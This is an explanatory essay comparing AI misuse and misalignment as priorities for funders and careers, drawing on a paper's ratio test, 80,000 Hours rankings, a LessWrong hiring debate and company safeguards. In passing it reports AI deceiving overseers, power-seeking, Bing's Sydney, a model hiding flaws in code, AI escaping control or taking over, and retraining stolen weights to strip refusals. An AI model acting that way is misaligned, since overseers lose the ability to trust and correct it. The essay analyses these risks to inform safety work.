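They call an AI system aligned to the extent that it acts as its developer intended. If the developer does not want a chatbot to help anyone build a biological weapon, a chatbot that refuses such a request is better aligned than one that complies. Alignment work in this sense includes many measures that would count as misuse safeguards in the industry-coverage argument, and it can reduce both accidents and misuse by customers.

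It can also make a product better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training. The technique can teach a model to write better summaries or to decline harmful requests. Companies already have strong reasons to pay for better summaries, so a foundation that pays for them may only replace company money. Guest and colleagues advise public-interest funders to favour projects with the highest ratio:

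reduction in large-scale risk ÷ increase in usefulness

Guest and colleagues give three reasons to expect companies to neglect projects that score well. A company that spends heavily on reducing large-scale risk may fall behind its competitors. It can see quickly whether customers like a product, but has no easy way to tell whether a rare catastrophe has become less likely. It may also keep much of the profit from an AI system while bearing less of the damage from a disaster, though the researchers did not measure how far this holds.

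As a hypothetical example, suppose that a foundation scores three projects of equal cost:

| Project | Risk reduction | Usefulness | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing better summaries | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Detecting when an AI deceives its overseers | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Refusing help with biological weapons | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Someone who accepts the industry-coverage argument would fund the work on deception and leave the work on refusals to companies. A donor using the ratio test would favour the work on refusals. They would also reject the work on summaries, which a donor who simply backs "alignment" might accept.

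A high ratio is not enough to justify a grant. A project that scores 0.1 for risk reduction and 0.01 for usefulness has the highest ratio of all, 10, but achieves almost nothing. The ratio indicates which work companies are likely to neglect, but a foundation still has to ask how much risk the work would remove. Guest and colleagues' checklist for funders starts with that question, then asks whether the work could increase risk and whether anything could prevent that.

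Usefulness is also an imperfect guide to what companies will pay for. In one case from the paper, OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible. A tester posing as an anti-AI radical got this version to suggest assassinating leaders in the field and to name them. OpenAI then trained the model further to make it less harmful. This further training probably did little to make the model more useful, but releasing the first version would have been reckless and embarrassing. For misuse this obvious, the industry-coverage argument seems to predict company behaviour better than the ratio test.

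Guest and colleagues suggest projects that are less likely to bring a company such immediate benefits, including preventing AI systems from seeking excessive power, making them more honest, and building model organisms of misalignment. They also suggest anomaly detection, which looks for unusual behaviour by an AI and could reveal either an accident or misuse. Some of the paper's reviewers disagreed with these examples, and a project's score may depend on its details, so Guest and colleagues recommend asking outside experts to look for flaws before making a grant. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author, later served on SFF's Main Track panel.

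The test does not rule out all useful work. As a funder spends more, it runs out of projects with very high ratios and moves on to those with lower ones. A small foundation should therefore be pickier about commercial value than a government with a large research budget.

### Alignment grants that increase risk

Even a project that passes the ratio test can do harm. Human feedback made GPT-4 more useful, and the extra revenue may have helped OpenAI train more capable and potentially more dangerous models. Partial success can also make people complacent. Guest and colleagues think Microsoft could have used existing methods to make its Bing chatbot, Sydney, less obviously misaligned. They suggest Sydney's failure may have been good for the world, because it alerted people to the problem without causing much harm, and the available fixes might not have worked on more capable systems.

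Another danger is that alignment work makes a system safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for everyone else. Suppose a release would earn the developer $10 billion and a catastrophe would cost it $50 billion. The developer will release the system if the chance of catastrophe is below 20 per cent. If society would gain $20 billion from the release but lose $1 trillion in a catastrophe, the release is worthwhile for society only if the chance is below 2 per cent.

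In this example, a grant that cuts the chance from 30 per cent to 10 per cent makes matters worse, because the developer releases a system it would otherwise have withheld. A grant that cuts the chance to 1 per cent is valuable. Guest and colleagues call the range in between a "dangerous valley". This valley can arise with accidents or misuse, and they suggest governments deal with it by licensing risky systems. A donor who pays for alignment research may therefore need someone else to pay for the policy work that makes the research safe to use.

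### The bad principal problem

Alignment makes misuse worse when the person the AI obeys wants to do harm. Guest and colleagues call this the bad principal problem, where the principal is whoever the AI is aligned with. A totalitarian government, for instance, might use AI for mass surveillance. Better alignment would make the system more helpful to that government and less likely to cause an accident that hurts the government itself. It would also give a ruler who is wary of unpredictable AI less reason to avoid relying on it.

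The problem does not arise when a customer asks a company's chatbot for help with a weapon and the company objects, because a better-aligned model is more likely to follow the company's wishes and refuse. But if the customer obtains the model's trained parameters, either by theft or because the model is open-weight, he can retrain it to obey him instead. Guest and colleagues cite 2023 research which found that this took only hundreds of dollars and consumer-grade computers.

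How much this matters depends on who is likely to control powerful AI. Let *p* be the chance that a malicious person or group controls a given system. Suppose that an alignment method lowers the chance of catastrophe by *a* percentage points if the controller is well-meaning, and raises it by *b* points if the controller is malicious. The average benefit is:

(1 − *p*) × *a* − *p* × *b*

The method helps overall only if *p* is less than *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). If *a* is 5 and *b* is 20, the threshold is 20 per cent. If *p* is 10 per cent, the method lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2.5 percentage points on average. Halving *p* to 5 per cent raises this benefit to 3.75 points, a 50 per cent increase, with no further alignment research.

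These numbers are invented, and Guest and colleagues do not estimate the real ones. They expect funders can manage the problem well enough for alignment work to be highly beneficial. Even so, a funder who backs only alignment relies on others to reduce *p*. AI companies can reduce it by protecting their models from theft, but they have little influence over a hostile government that builds its own system, and they may be the bad principal themselves. It is therefore risky to assume that companies will handle all misuse.

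A funder could instead fund both alignment research and work on who gets access to powerful AI. Guest and colleagues recommend better security for trained parameters, possible limits on releasing them, and government control over access to the largest computing clusters. They also suggest that companies let people use a model through a website without handing over its parameters, so the company can still restrict harmful uses.

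Some philanthropic money already goes to this kind of work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* records a $4.1 million round in 2024 for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, mechanisms built into AI hardware to verify or enforce rules about its use. If these mechanisms worked, they could constrain an AI's owner even if the AI obeyed that owner perfectly.

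## How 80,000 Hours ranks misuse and loss of control

80,000 Hours ranks the problems it considers the world's most pressing, to show readers where one more worker would do the most good. Since April 2025, it has concentrated on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to advanced AI.

The ranking reaches readers through a career guide, articles on each problem, a podcast and a job board. 80,000 Hours also offers an automated career adviser that anyone can use, and free calls with its staff for people who apply. It says that more than a million people visit its site each year and that thousands have changed careers because of its work. Other organisations also spread the advice. Small Wars Journal's *80,000 Hours’ List of The Most Pressing World Problems* (2026) reprints the ranking,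 and *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* takes most of its job listings from 80,000 Hours and another careers adviser, Probably Good.

The ranking is not independent of the largest AI safety funder. *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024) names Open Philanthropy in a footnote as 80,000 Hours' largest funder. 80,000 Hours also draws on research and advice from the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, when comparing problems. If both put misalignment ahead of misuse, their agreement is weaker evidence than if the two organisations were unconnected.

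### How one AI entry became several

In 2016, 80,000 Hours gave AI its highest rating. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, AI was over a thousand times more promising on the organisation's baseline assumptions than health in developing countries, which came last. For years one profile covered AI risk as a whole, though 80,000 Hours acknowledges in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* that it was primarily about powerful AI developing goals at odds with human interests.

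Hilton, who wrote the 2022 version of the problem profile, focused on AI systems that seek power because he saw them as the biggest issue. But *Summary of 80k's AI problem profile* also mentions misuse, such as totalitarian governments using AI for surveillance or a lone attacker using it to develop a biological weapon. The attacker might need only a laptop and a freely available model.

80,000 Hours gave misuse more prominence in August 2024. It described three dangers: biological weapons, stronger authoritarian governments, and AI that makes war more likely or more destructive. It thought work on some of these might be "just as impactful" as work to avoid creating power-seeking AI by accident.

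The same update moved AI governance and policy above technical safety research in 80,000 Hours' career ranking. One reason was that good governance would reduce misuse and other risks as well as misalignment. 80,000 Hours thought it plausible, though highly uncertain, that risks other than misalignment could account for most of the bad outcomes from transformative AI. It also considered governance a less developed field than technical research. This is a kind of neglectedness argument, but it favours work that addresses both misuse and misalignment.

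On 26 June 2025, 80,000 Hours revised its list of problems, adding an entry near the top on AI-enabled power grabs, in which a small group uses AI to take or keep control of one or more countries. It published a separate profile of catastrophic AI misuse the same month. In July, it published *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* (Fenwick and Qureshi, 2025), which replaced its broader 2022 profile.

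Misuse therefore went from being a small part of the top entry to having its own entry lower on the list. The top entry had also become narrower, so the move may not be a demotion. The announcement of the new list did not mention misuse by name, and 80,000 Hours gave no sign that it now considered misuse less dangerous.

### Where misuse appears on the present list

The 80,000 Hours site menu now divides problems into seven "core problems" and six "emerging priorities". The core problems are listed in this order: loss of control, extreme power concentration, engineered pandemics, great power conflict, factory farming, global health and climate change. Catastrophic AI misuse is the last emerging priority, after topics such as the moral status of digital minds and the governance of space. "Loss of control" is a new label for what 80,000 Hours still called "Power-seeking AI systems" in June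 2026.

The menu misleadingly makes misuse look less important than climate change. On its ranking page in March 2026, 80,000 Hours placed the emerging priorities between pandemics and great power conflict, well above climate change. Its career guide even suggests that the right person could do more good by pioneering an emerging issue than by working on one of the top three. However, its examples there are gradual disempowerment (in which people slowly cede control to AI), the moral status of digital minds, and AI tools for governance, but not misuse.

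Several entries also cover harm that people would cause deliberately with AI:

| Harm | Where it appears | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses AI to help create a pandemic | Engineered pandemics and catastrophic AI misuse | Top three; emerging priority |
| A leader or small group uses AI to seize or keep power | Extreme power concentration | Top three |
| Rival powers fight a war with weapons that AI helped to develop | Great power conflict and catastrophic AI misuse | Core problem below the top three; emerging priority |
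| An attacker uses AI for cyberattacks or to invent a new kind of weapon | Catastrophic AI misuse | Emerging priority |

*Catastrophic AI misuse* identifies biological weapons as the new destructive technology that worries 80,000 Hours most. They also feature in its third-ranked problem, because advances in AI may make such weapons easier to create. The most worrying form of misuse therefore ranks high on the list under another name. Power grabs do too, if misuse means any deliberate use of AI to do damage. 80,000 Hours files a podcast debate about power grabs under catastrophic AI misuse.

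Ranking pandemics highly does little to promote work on AI misuse safeguards, though. To address pandemics, the 80,000 Hours guide recommends measures such as testing waste water for new pathogens and stockpiling protective equipment, which would help against any outbreak, however it began. 80,000 Hours covers work on making AI models better at refusing dangerous requests in its lower-ranked misuse profile.

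### The reasons behind the ranking

In its case for worrying about misuse, 80,000 Hours argues that AI may compress decades of scientific research into a few years. Some of that research could produce new weapons of mass destruction before governments have agreed on how to control them. Countries might then start arms races that end in war, or a terrorist group might use the weapons.

Parts of the profile make the danger look smaller. 80,000 Hours thinks cyberattacks alone are unlikely to threaten human survival, and that any such threat would come mostly from attackers gaining access to something worse, such as nuclear weapons. It also thinks terrorists and rogue states are less likely than major powers to have AI that can create new weapons of mass destruction, because large companies and governments such as those of the United States and China will probably control the most capable systems.

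This is the closest the profile comes to the industry-coverage argument. If companies control the best AI, their decisions about access will affect who can misuse it. 80,000 Hours makes this claim about who will have the technology, but does not infer that companies will spend enough on safeguards. It also lists ways their control could fail. Attackers might get around a model's safeguards, steal the model or use an open-weight one.

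The remedies 80,000 Hours proposes also suggest that its ranking doesn't rest on the argument that industry already covers misuse. It notes that Anthropic and OpenAI already train their models to refuse some dangerous requests, but it still suggests making developers legally liable for foreseeable harm, which would give them strong incentives to prevent misuse. Such a law would be mostly unnecessary if existing incentives were strong enough. In its profile of power-seeking AI, 80,000 Hours suggests clarifying liability for much the same reason, so it seems to regard company incentives as inadequate for both risks.

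In the 80,000 Hours article *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, Qureshi (2026) argues that AI companies do not fully account for the risks they impose on society, because they want to make money and feel pressure to move quickly, and that political leaders have elections to think about. She concludes that the problem needs people who put safety first. The risks she describes include dangerous groups misusing AI as well as systems that escape human control. The industry-coverage argument depends on companies neglecting misalignment much more than misuse, but she does not claim that they do.

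The misuse profile does not assess neglectedness or estimate how many people work on the problem or how much anyone spends on it. The profile of power-seeking AI, by contrast, has a section arguing that the work is neglected and tractable. The omission may simply reflect a shortage of staff time. 80,000 Hours says it can write only an article or two on many topics and puts more effort into its highest priorities. It labels the misuse profile "medium-depth".

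The evidence in the profile also does not allow a comparison with loss of control. 80,000 Hours cites a 2023 survey in which 73 per cent of the AI researchers who answered the question were substantially or extremely concerned about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. But 86 per cent were that concerned about false information such as deepfakes, which has no entry of its own near the top of the list. The survey did not separate how likely people thought a harm was from how bad they thought it would be.

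80,000 Hours uses neglectedness to argue for work on power grabs. In its 2025 revision, it was unsure how likely or severe power grabs might be, but thought they might be even more important to work on than AI takeover because so few people were working on them. It cautioned that the problem might look less pressing once more people had studied it, and that solving the other problems on the list might leave little extra danger from power grabs.

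The formula for the value of an extra dollar, applied to workers, shows how much a low headcount could matter here. Suppose that 50 people work on power concentration and 1,000 on alignment and control. If progress depends on the logarithm of the number of workers, an extra person does equal good in each field when:

scale × solvability for power concentration = 1/20 × scale × solvability for loss of control

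Someone could therefore think power concentration is a much smaller or harder problem and still rank the two about equally. 80,000 Hours ranks them almost equally but has not published the scores behind that judgement, so readers cannot tell how much neglectedness contributed to it.

A podcast debate in September 2026 compared these two risks. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, Katja Grace, a founder of the research group AI Impacts, argued that a takeover by misaligned AI is both more likely and worse than a human power grab. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, thought the two risks were comparable and wanted power grabs to get far more attention, partly because people who lead countries and AI companies have often sought power. They disagreed about probability and severity, which can't be settled by counting the people who work on each risk. Both favoured slowing AI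 development, so the choice between the risks may matter less to someone working on a measure that reduces both.

### Counting the people

80,000 Hours has published several headcounts, each of a different group:

| When | Group | Estimate | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | People working to reduce catastrophic risks from AI | About 300 | 80,000 Hours' own estimate |
| February 2026 | People working on existential risks from AI | 1,100, possibly an undercount | An outside analysis from 2025 |
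| February 2026 | People focused on the most important risks from AGI | A few thousand | 80,000 Hours' own estimate |
| March 2026 | People working to reduce AI risks | Fewer than 10,000 | Not given |
| June 2026 | People researching alignment and control | About 1,000 | An outside analysis from September 2025 |
| June 2026 | People directly focused on preventing AI-enabled concentration of power | Tens | No relevant source given |

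A note in the 80,000 Hours guide traces its figure of 1,000 for alignment and control to an analysis by Stephen McAleese, who estimated that about 600 technical and 500 non-technical researchers worked full-time on AI safety. Many of the non-technical researchers probably study policy or strategy. If alignment and control research means technical work, the figure should be at most 600.

In its profile of power-seeking AI, 80,000 Hours uses 1,100 as an estimate of everyone working on catastrophic risks from AI, which should include people who work on catastrophic misuse. Elsewhere, the same figure is a count of alignment researchers alone, so subtracting one count from the other would not show how many people work on misuse.

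The estimate of "tens" for power concentration has even less support. The guide's note for it cites a book of historical economic statistics, apparently by mistake. 80,000 Hours similarly says on its ranking page that only a handful of people work on power grabs. Insiders may be able to count such a small field informally, but nobody else can check their count.

The 1,100 figure may be too low because it covers only organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety. This probably leaves out more people in misuse than in alignment. A biologist who screens orders for dangerous DNA may work for a biosecurity group, and an engineer who blocks hackers may belong to an ordinary security team. Job categories do not separate the two risks either. *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* lists a national security job at Security Level 5 under "AI safety & policy". The company wants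 to protect AI infrastructure from hostile states, so someone in that job could help prevent misuse by stopping spies from stealing a model, but would count towards AI safety in general.

A reader asked Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, whether anyone had separately counted the people working on misalignment and misuse. Todd replied that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predicting events, but that these were still unpublished. Based on his knowledge of the organisations involved, he was fairly confident that thousands of people worked on misalignment. He thought that many of the other main risks received less attention, but he gave no figure for misuse.

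Todd's comment that other risks are less crowded may not apply to misuse. If it does, a simple headcount would favour misuse over alignment. However, his "thousands" is well above the 1,000 in the guide, and 80,000 Hours has not published separate figures for alignment and misuse, so its numbers cannot show which is more neglected.

The guide's spending figures have a similar gap. 80,000 Hours counted only government and grant money in its figure of $1 billion a year for alignment and control, not what AI companies pay their own alignment teams. The guide's chart also omits company spending on misuse, so readers cannot use it to test the argument about industry coverage.

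The closest estimate of spending on biological misuse is the figure for preventing catastrophic pandemics, for which the same chart gives an upper estimate of $10 billion. But 80,000 Hours thinks that probably less than $100 million goes to the efforts that look most effective against the worst cases, because much of the rest pays for things like vaccines against known diseases. The field therefore has ten times the $1 billion spent on alignment and control by the broad count, but probably less than a tenth of it by the narrow one. A fair comparison would apply an equally strict test to the alignment money, and 80,000 Hours has not published such a comparison.

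### Misuse as work for government

In *AI safety in national security*, a career review that was new in November 2026, 80,000 Hours describes the US government as one of the best places to work on stopping AI misuse, because it has the resources and power to defend against AI risks from other actors. Defence spending also influences what AI companies build, so officials can press for particular safety features.

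Under this advice, government does much of the work of preventing misuse that the industry-coverage argument leaves to companies. Officials can act against a foreign weapons programme or a terrorist group that uses a stolen model, neither of which is a company's customer. They can also change companies' incentives by deciding what the government will buy. If companies could be trusted to prevent misuse by themselves, preventing it would be a much weaker reason to work in government.

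Public funding also affects donors and workers differently. A foundation has reason to spend elsewhere if the government already pays for a project, but a job seeker needs an employer who can pay. In its summary of the review, 80,000 Hours says that relatively few people in national security understand the full range of risks from advanced AI. So the field can have plenty of money and staff and still lack the expertise a new recruit would bring.

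Few readers can follow the advice, because most of the government roles require US citizenship, many require a security clearance, and hiring is slow. The organisation also warns of a serious risk of doing harm, for example by lending legitimacy to dangerous uses of AI. It argues for the work by citing threats from other actors, but national security agencies are themselves responsible for some of the most dangerous uses it describes, including autonomous weapons and cyber operations. An employee might help stop a terrorist from misusing AI while making it easier for the government to misuse it.

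## Advice on choosing between a misuse job and an alignment job

Someone who wants to prevent misuse can also work for an AI company. In 2025 Dave Orr, who had just left Google DeepMind to lead Anthropic's Safeguards team, advertised such jobs on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers. One reader of his post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, replied with an unusually explicit argument for working on alignment instead.

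Anthropic had activated stricter protections, called ASL-3, for its Claude Opus 4 model in case the model could help people do serious harm. Orr's team built classifiers and probes to check every turn of every conversation with Opus for dangerous content and suppress it. He argued that the danger was growing because models were becoming more capable and autonomous, and that the technical problem was hard. A security professional testing a system and a criminal attacking one may ask for the same help, and much of the biology that could help make a weapon is also useful in teaching. The team therefore had to consider the request, the model's answer and account information together, and to stop disasters without blocking useful work.

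Orr wanted people with a strong machine learning background for both junior and senior roles, and did not require safety experience. He did not claim that misuse was more neglected than misalignment.

### The case against the job

The critic thought that preventing misuse of Anthropic's service would reduce the chance of catastrophe much less than work on misalignment would, and gave several reasons:

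1. Misuse poses less risk than misalignment.
2. Misuse through a company's own service is much more on track to be solved, or at least to have a cheap solution.
3. Safeguards on the service address only a small fraction of misuse, because attackers can also use open-weight models, which the critic put 6 to 12 months behind the best ones, or stolen models.
4. Most of the misuse risk from company services comes from other companies' models. Anthropic's safeguards probably won't make those models safer, while alignment work at Anthropic or outside the big companies might improve safety at several of them.

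The critic concluded that most people who could do the job could do something better, such as work on misalignment.

Of the critic's claims, only the one that misuse is on track to be solved concerns neglectedness. It resembles the industry-coverage argument, but the critic did not say that commercial incentives would produce the solution. Orr's account of how hard it is to tell harmful requests from harmless ones gives some reason to doubt that the solution is near. The critic's other claims are about the size of the two risks and how much of each a single team can address, and they could be right even if hardly anyone worked on misuse.

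The point about stolen and open-weight models doesn't favour alignment over all misuse work. The critic expected thieves to steal powerful models by default, which is a reason to protect them better. 80,000 Hours' *AI security* says that few people have both security skills and expertise in AI, even at the leading AI companies, and that AI security uses methods similar to those of other cybersecurity work. An experienced security engineer could therefore accept everything the critic wrote about Anthropic's service and still choose a job that prevents misuse.

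The industry-coverage argument also does little to help someone choose between teams at Anthropic, because the company funds both its Safeguards and Alignment Science teams. The argument is stronger for a researcher who would otherwise work independently on problems that no company funds.

### Whether the work transfers

An Anthropic employee, apparently Orr himself, agreed that alignment was extremely important but disputed the claim that safeguards stay within one company. He said that safety measures at one company put pressure on others to match them, and that Anthropic had influenced him when he worked at Google DeepMind. This is first-hand evidence, but it comes from a single recruiter, who did not say which measures had influenced him. Another reader thought that safeguards could easily spread if Anthropic kept publishing the research behind them, and someone replying for the company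 said it planned to. Publication makes a method easier to copy, but a competitor must still pay to run it on its own service and accept that it will sometimes block harmless customers.

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all begun saying that their most powerful models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons. The companies said they used classifiers to block dangerous answers. These similar defences fit the idea that safeguards spread from one company to another, but the companies may have arrived at the same solution separately because they faced the same problem.

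Another participant in the LessWrong discussion thought the main case for the job was that it might help with misalignment. The methods, policies and political support that people develop around misuse might carry over. This participant had no firm estimate of how much would transfer, but thought one could reasonably argue that safeguards work helps with misalignment about as much as fairly thoughtful work on Anthropic's Alignment Science team. The case is stronger for someone who deliberately looks for methods that transfer, or who builds safeguards against misalignment directly.

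Methods from misuse work may carry over to alignment. An essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog proposes catching misaligned models with many largely independent defences, including adversarial tests of their behaviour and monitoring soon after release. A team that already checks every conversation for signs of danger has much of the experience this would require. But a classifier that recognises a request for help with a weapon may miss a model that hides a flaw in ordinary-looking code. The essay is also optimistic only about AI systems at about the level of a human expert, so the same defences may not be enough for much more capable ones.

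To illustrate these replies, suppose that misuse and misalignment each carry a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. Suppose also that companies' own services account for 40 per cent of the misuse risk, and Anthropic's service for a quarter of that. Safeguards that help only Anthropic can then address 1 percentage point of risk. If alignment findings spread to companies responsible for half of the misalignment risk, they can address 5 points. A worker who could remove the same small fraction of either amount would do five times as much good in alignment, even though the two problems are equally large and the calculation does not include neglectedness.

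| What the safeguards work achieves | Risk it addresses | Value of alignment work relative to safeguards work |
|---|---|---|
| Helps only Anthropic | 1 point | 5 |
| Spreads to companies with half of the misuse risk from company services | 2 points | 2.5 |
| Spreads to every company | 4 points | 1.25 |
| Spreads to half, and is a fifth as useful against misalignment as alignment work | 3 points | 1.7 |
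| Spreads to half, and is three fifths as useful against misalignment | 5 points | 1 |

Under these assumptions, the safeguards job is better only if its methods either help a great deal with misalignment, or help a little and spread very widely. For someone who thinks misuse is the smaller risk, the methods would have to transfer even more.

The participant who took transfer seriously still advised people who want to reduce misalignment to prefer the Alignment Science team, or other work aimed directly at misalignment, unless they are much better suited to safeguards work or have a particularly exciting project. A safeguards job would be the better choice if it helped equally with misalignment, because it would also prevent misuse. But the participant regarded such a high degree of transfer as a reasonable view rather than an established fact, and it depends on what the new employee gets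 to do. Someone who spends the year reducing false alarms in a biology classifier may learn little about misaligned models. An applicant could therefore ask how much of the job would go towards methods that help with both problems.

### Fit and replacement

Which job someone should take depends on the person as well as on how the fields compare. 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful* defines personal fit as a person's chance of succeeding in a job compared to average, and says it matters even more than people think because performance differs so much. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, though written for people who want to enter that field, advises that great work in areas such as policy, security or biological risk is probably better than mediocre alignment research, because a small share of people account for much of the impact.

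The other consideration is who would do the job instead. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* points out that the next-best candidate would usually have taken the job and would probably have had similar values and skills. A simple estimate of the difference one person makes is therefore:

value of the work × (your output − the next candidate's output)

Suppose that alignment work is worth three times as much as safeguards work on average, and that an engineer would be 5 per cent more productive than the next candidate in an alignment job and 30 per cent more productive in a safeguards job. If the next candidate's output in either job is 1, the engineer adds 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 in alignment and 1 × 0.30 = 0.30 in safeguards. This engineer would add twice as much value in the safeguards job, even though alignment work is worth more on average.

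The result reverses if nobody else suitable wants the alignment job. The next candidate's output is then zero, so the engineer would add 3 × 1.05 = 3.15 by taking it. The rejected candidate's next job also matters. If the engineer takes the safeguards job, alignment still gains a worker if the rejected candidate goes into alignment, but not if that candidate goes back to building advertising software.

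Because Orr did not require safety experience, Anthropic could recruit from the large pool of people who know machine learning. This probably makes a safety-minded engineer easier to replace on his team than in a job that requires years of alignment research. Managers may be harder to replace. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* reports that AI safety employers in two surveys had the most trouble filling senior management and operations roles. Orr was hiring managers too, so an experienced manager might make more difference on his team than as one more applicant for a research post.

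A job can also be worth taking for what it leads to. 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* argues that people who succeed in almost any field gain connections, credibility and money that they can later use on pressing problems. An engineer who does well in safeguards might use the reputation they earn there to move into alignment, though the benefit depends on making the move.

People seldom know in advance how good they will be at unfamiliar work. 80,000 Hours suggests a series of tests, each a bigger commitment than the one before: 2 to 5 hours of reading, 2 to 20 hours of conversations with people in the field, a project of one to four weeks, and only then an internship or further study. Candidates can stop when their answers no longer change. Starting with small tests matters because many moves fail. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated*, a critique of careers advisers including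 80,000 Hours, finds that someone who cares a great deal about having a direct personal impact can rationally attempt a career change that will probably fail. But the attempt may still be a poor use of a skilled worker for the field as a whole.

### What other advisers offer

80,000 Hours ranks misuse below loss of control, but Probably Good leaves more of the choice to the individual. It says in *More Probably Good content* that it aims to help people have as much impact as they can given their values, circumstances and motivations. Its job board had more than 1,600 roles in May 2026, according to *Probably Good's Quick takes* (2026), and users can filter them by cause area. Probably Good can give this kind of advice without deciding whether alignment or misuse is more neglected in general.

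BlueDot Impact, which trains people for work on AI safety and biosecurity, began in 2022 with courses on alignment and had added AI governance and biosecurity by late 2024. BlueDot's *Course portfolio vision* explains why it decided to broaden its teaching further in 2025. BlueDot's staff had concluded from OpenAI's o3 model that AI was advancing faster than their courses allowed for, and they interviewed more than 50 experts about what to do. Experts who were particularly worried about hostile users suggested central government control of AI, while those worried about concentrated power suggested the opposite.

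BlueDot prepares people for several kinds of defence because it does not know which will hold. It puts alignment research and protection against jailbreaks in the same layer of defence, which is meant to constrain dangerous AI. Biosecurity belongs to a layer that helps society withstand attacks. BlueDot offers 30-hour courses in technical AI safety and biosecurity, and students in the biosecurity course can choose between topics such as AI safeguards and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

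This is a good reason to teach many subjects, but it gives a student little help in choosing one. Suppose an attack has to get past three independent layers, each of which fails one time in ten, so the attack succeeds one time in a thousand. Halving the failure rate of any one layer halves the attack's chance of success, so the best layer to work on is the one that is easiest to improve. That may be a neglected layer, but BlueDot does not rank the layers by how easy they are to improve.

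MATS, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers, runs a 10-week fellowship in Berkeley and London. It pays fellows $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel, so they can test their fit cheaply. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists seven tracks for winter 2027. The largest, for experimental work, has more than 30 mentors or teams and covers both alignment topics, such as interpretability and control, and resistance to attack. The biosecurity track has nine mentors or teams, seven of which are also in the experimental track.

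MATS opened the biosecurity track in autumn 2026 because it thought AI models were giving people more help with laboratory work and speeding up biological design, and that existing defences had not been built for this. MATS wants projects that could make a real difference within 6 to 12 months. Its argument is mainly about urgency, and it does not say that alignment has become less important or that companies will neglect biological misuse.

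Some of the biosecurity projects would still fill gaps that companies might leave. Fellows in MATS's *SecureBio AI* stream can study how terrorists might misuse AI, build tests for dangerous abilities, or check that companies are taking suitable precautions. Another group of mentors works on protective equipment and shelters against engineered diseases, and is also open to research on how an AI might use biological weapons to take over. Work that began as protection against human attackers would then also help against misalignment.

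MATS fellows can also learn to use neglectedness as grantmakers do. In MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* stream, they help investigate grants for a team that gave out more than $150 million in 2025. They may assess the importance, neglectedness and tractability of possible projects and persuade researchers to take on important work that few others are doing.

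## What AI companies do about misuse and about misalignment

The industry-coverage argument depends on the claims that companies will pay to prevent misuse and that they will spend too little on preventing misalignment. Their conduct supports the misuse claim fairly well for the products they run themselves, but much less well for models that other people control. The misalignment claim has weakened since summer 2026, when model misbehavior began to interrupt training and delay releases.

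### Why companies want to prevent misuse

Misuse can cost an AI company money because victims may sue, regulators may impose penalties, and customers or job applicants may go elsewhere. When Anthropic filed publicly in October 2026 to sell shares on the stock market, it warned investors that people could use AI for cyberattacks or to design biological weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). It said it blocks such uses with guardrails and trusted access programmes, which limit the riskiest abilities to vetted users.

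Anthropic also warned that the damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. It could pay for far more damage than a struggling startup. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and press reports put its possible value at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. But if its model contributed to a disaster that did $5 trillion of damage, the owners could lose no more than the whole company, so they have a financial reason to guard against only the first $2 trillion or so.

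That limit applies equally to misalignment. The stronger commercial reason to work on misuse is that people already try to misuse chatbots every day, and when they succeed, journalists and customers can easily understand what went wrong.

Customers do not always want restrictions, though. The US government moved to restrict Anthropic's government business after the company opposed mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). In August 2026 a court ruled largely in Anthropic's favour, but in September an appeals court upheld a separate decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. If mass surveillance counts as misuse, commercial pressure will probably do little to prevent it, because the company loses a customer by preventing it.

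### Safeguards on the companies' own models

In July 2025 OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and carry out tasks, as "High" for biological risk under its own system for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the product could help a novice do severe biological harm. A company trying to minimize spending on safeguards could have waited for that evidence.

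OpenAI went further in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level above "High". It gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI probably gave up some sales with these limits, although it still released the model.

In the same week, OpenAI committed $1 billion to help operators of essential services defend themselves against cyberattacks, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports. Starting in the United States, OpenAI will provide AI tools, training and technical support. Some of the $1 billion may therefore be OpenAI's own products, counted at the price a customer would pay, which is more than they cost OpenAI to provide.

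Anthropic also restricted access to a powerful model, Mythos Preview, because of what it could do. In April 2026 the company offered it only to selected organisations for cybersecurity work. Claude Opus 5.5, launched in September, included safeguards against biological misuse.

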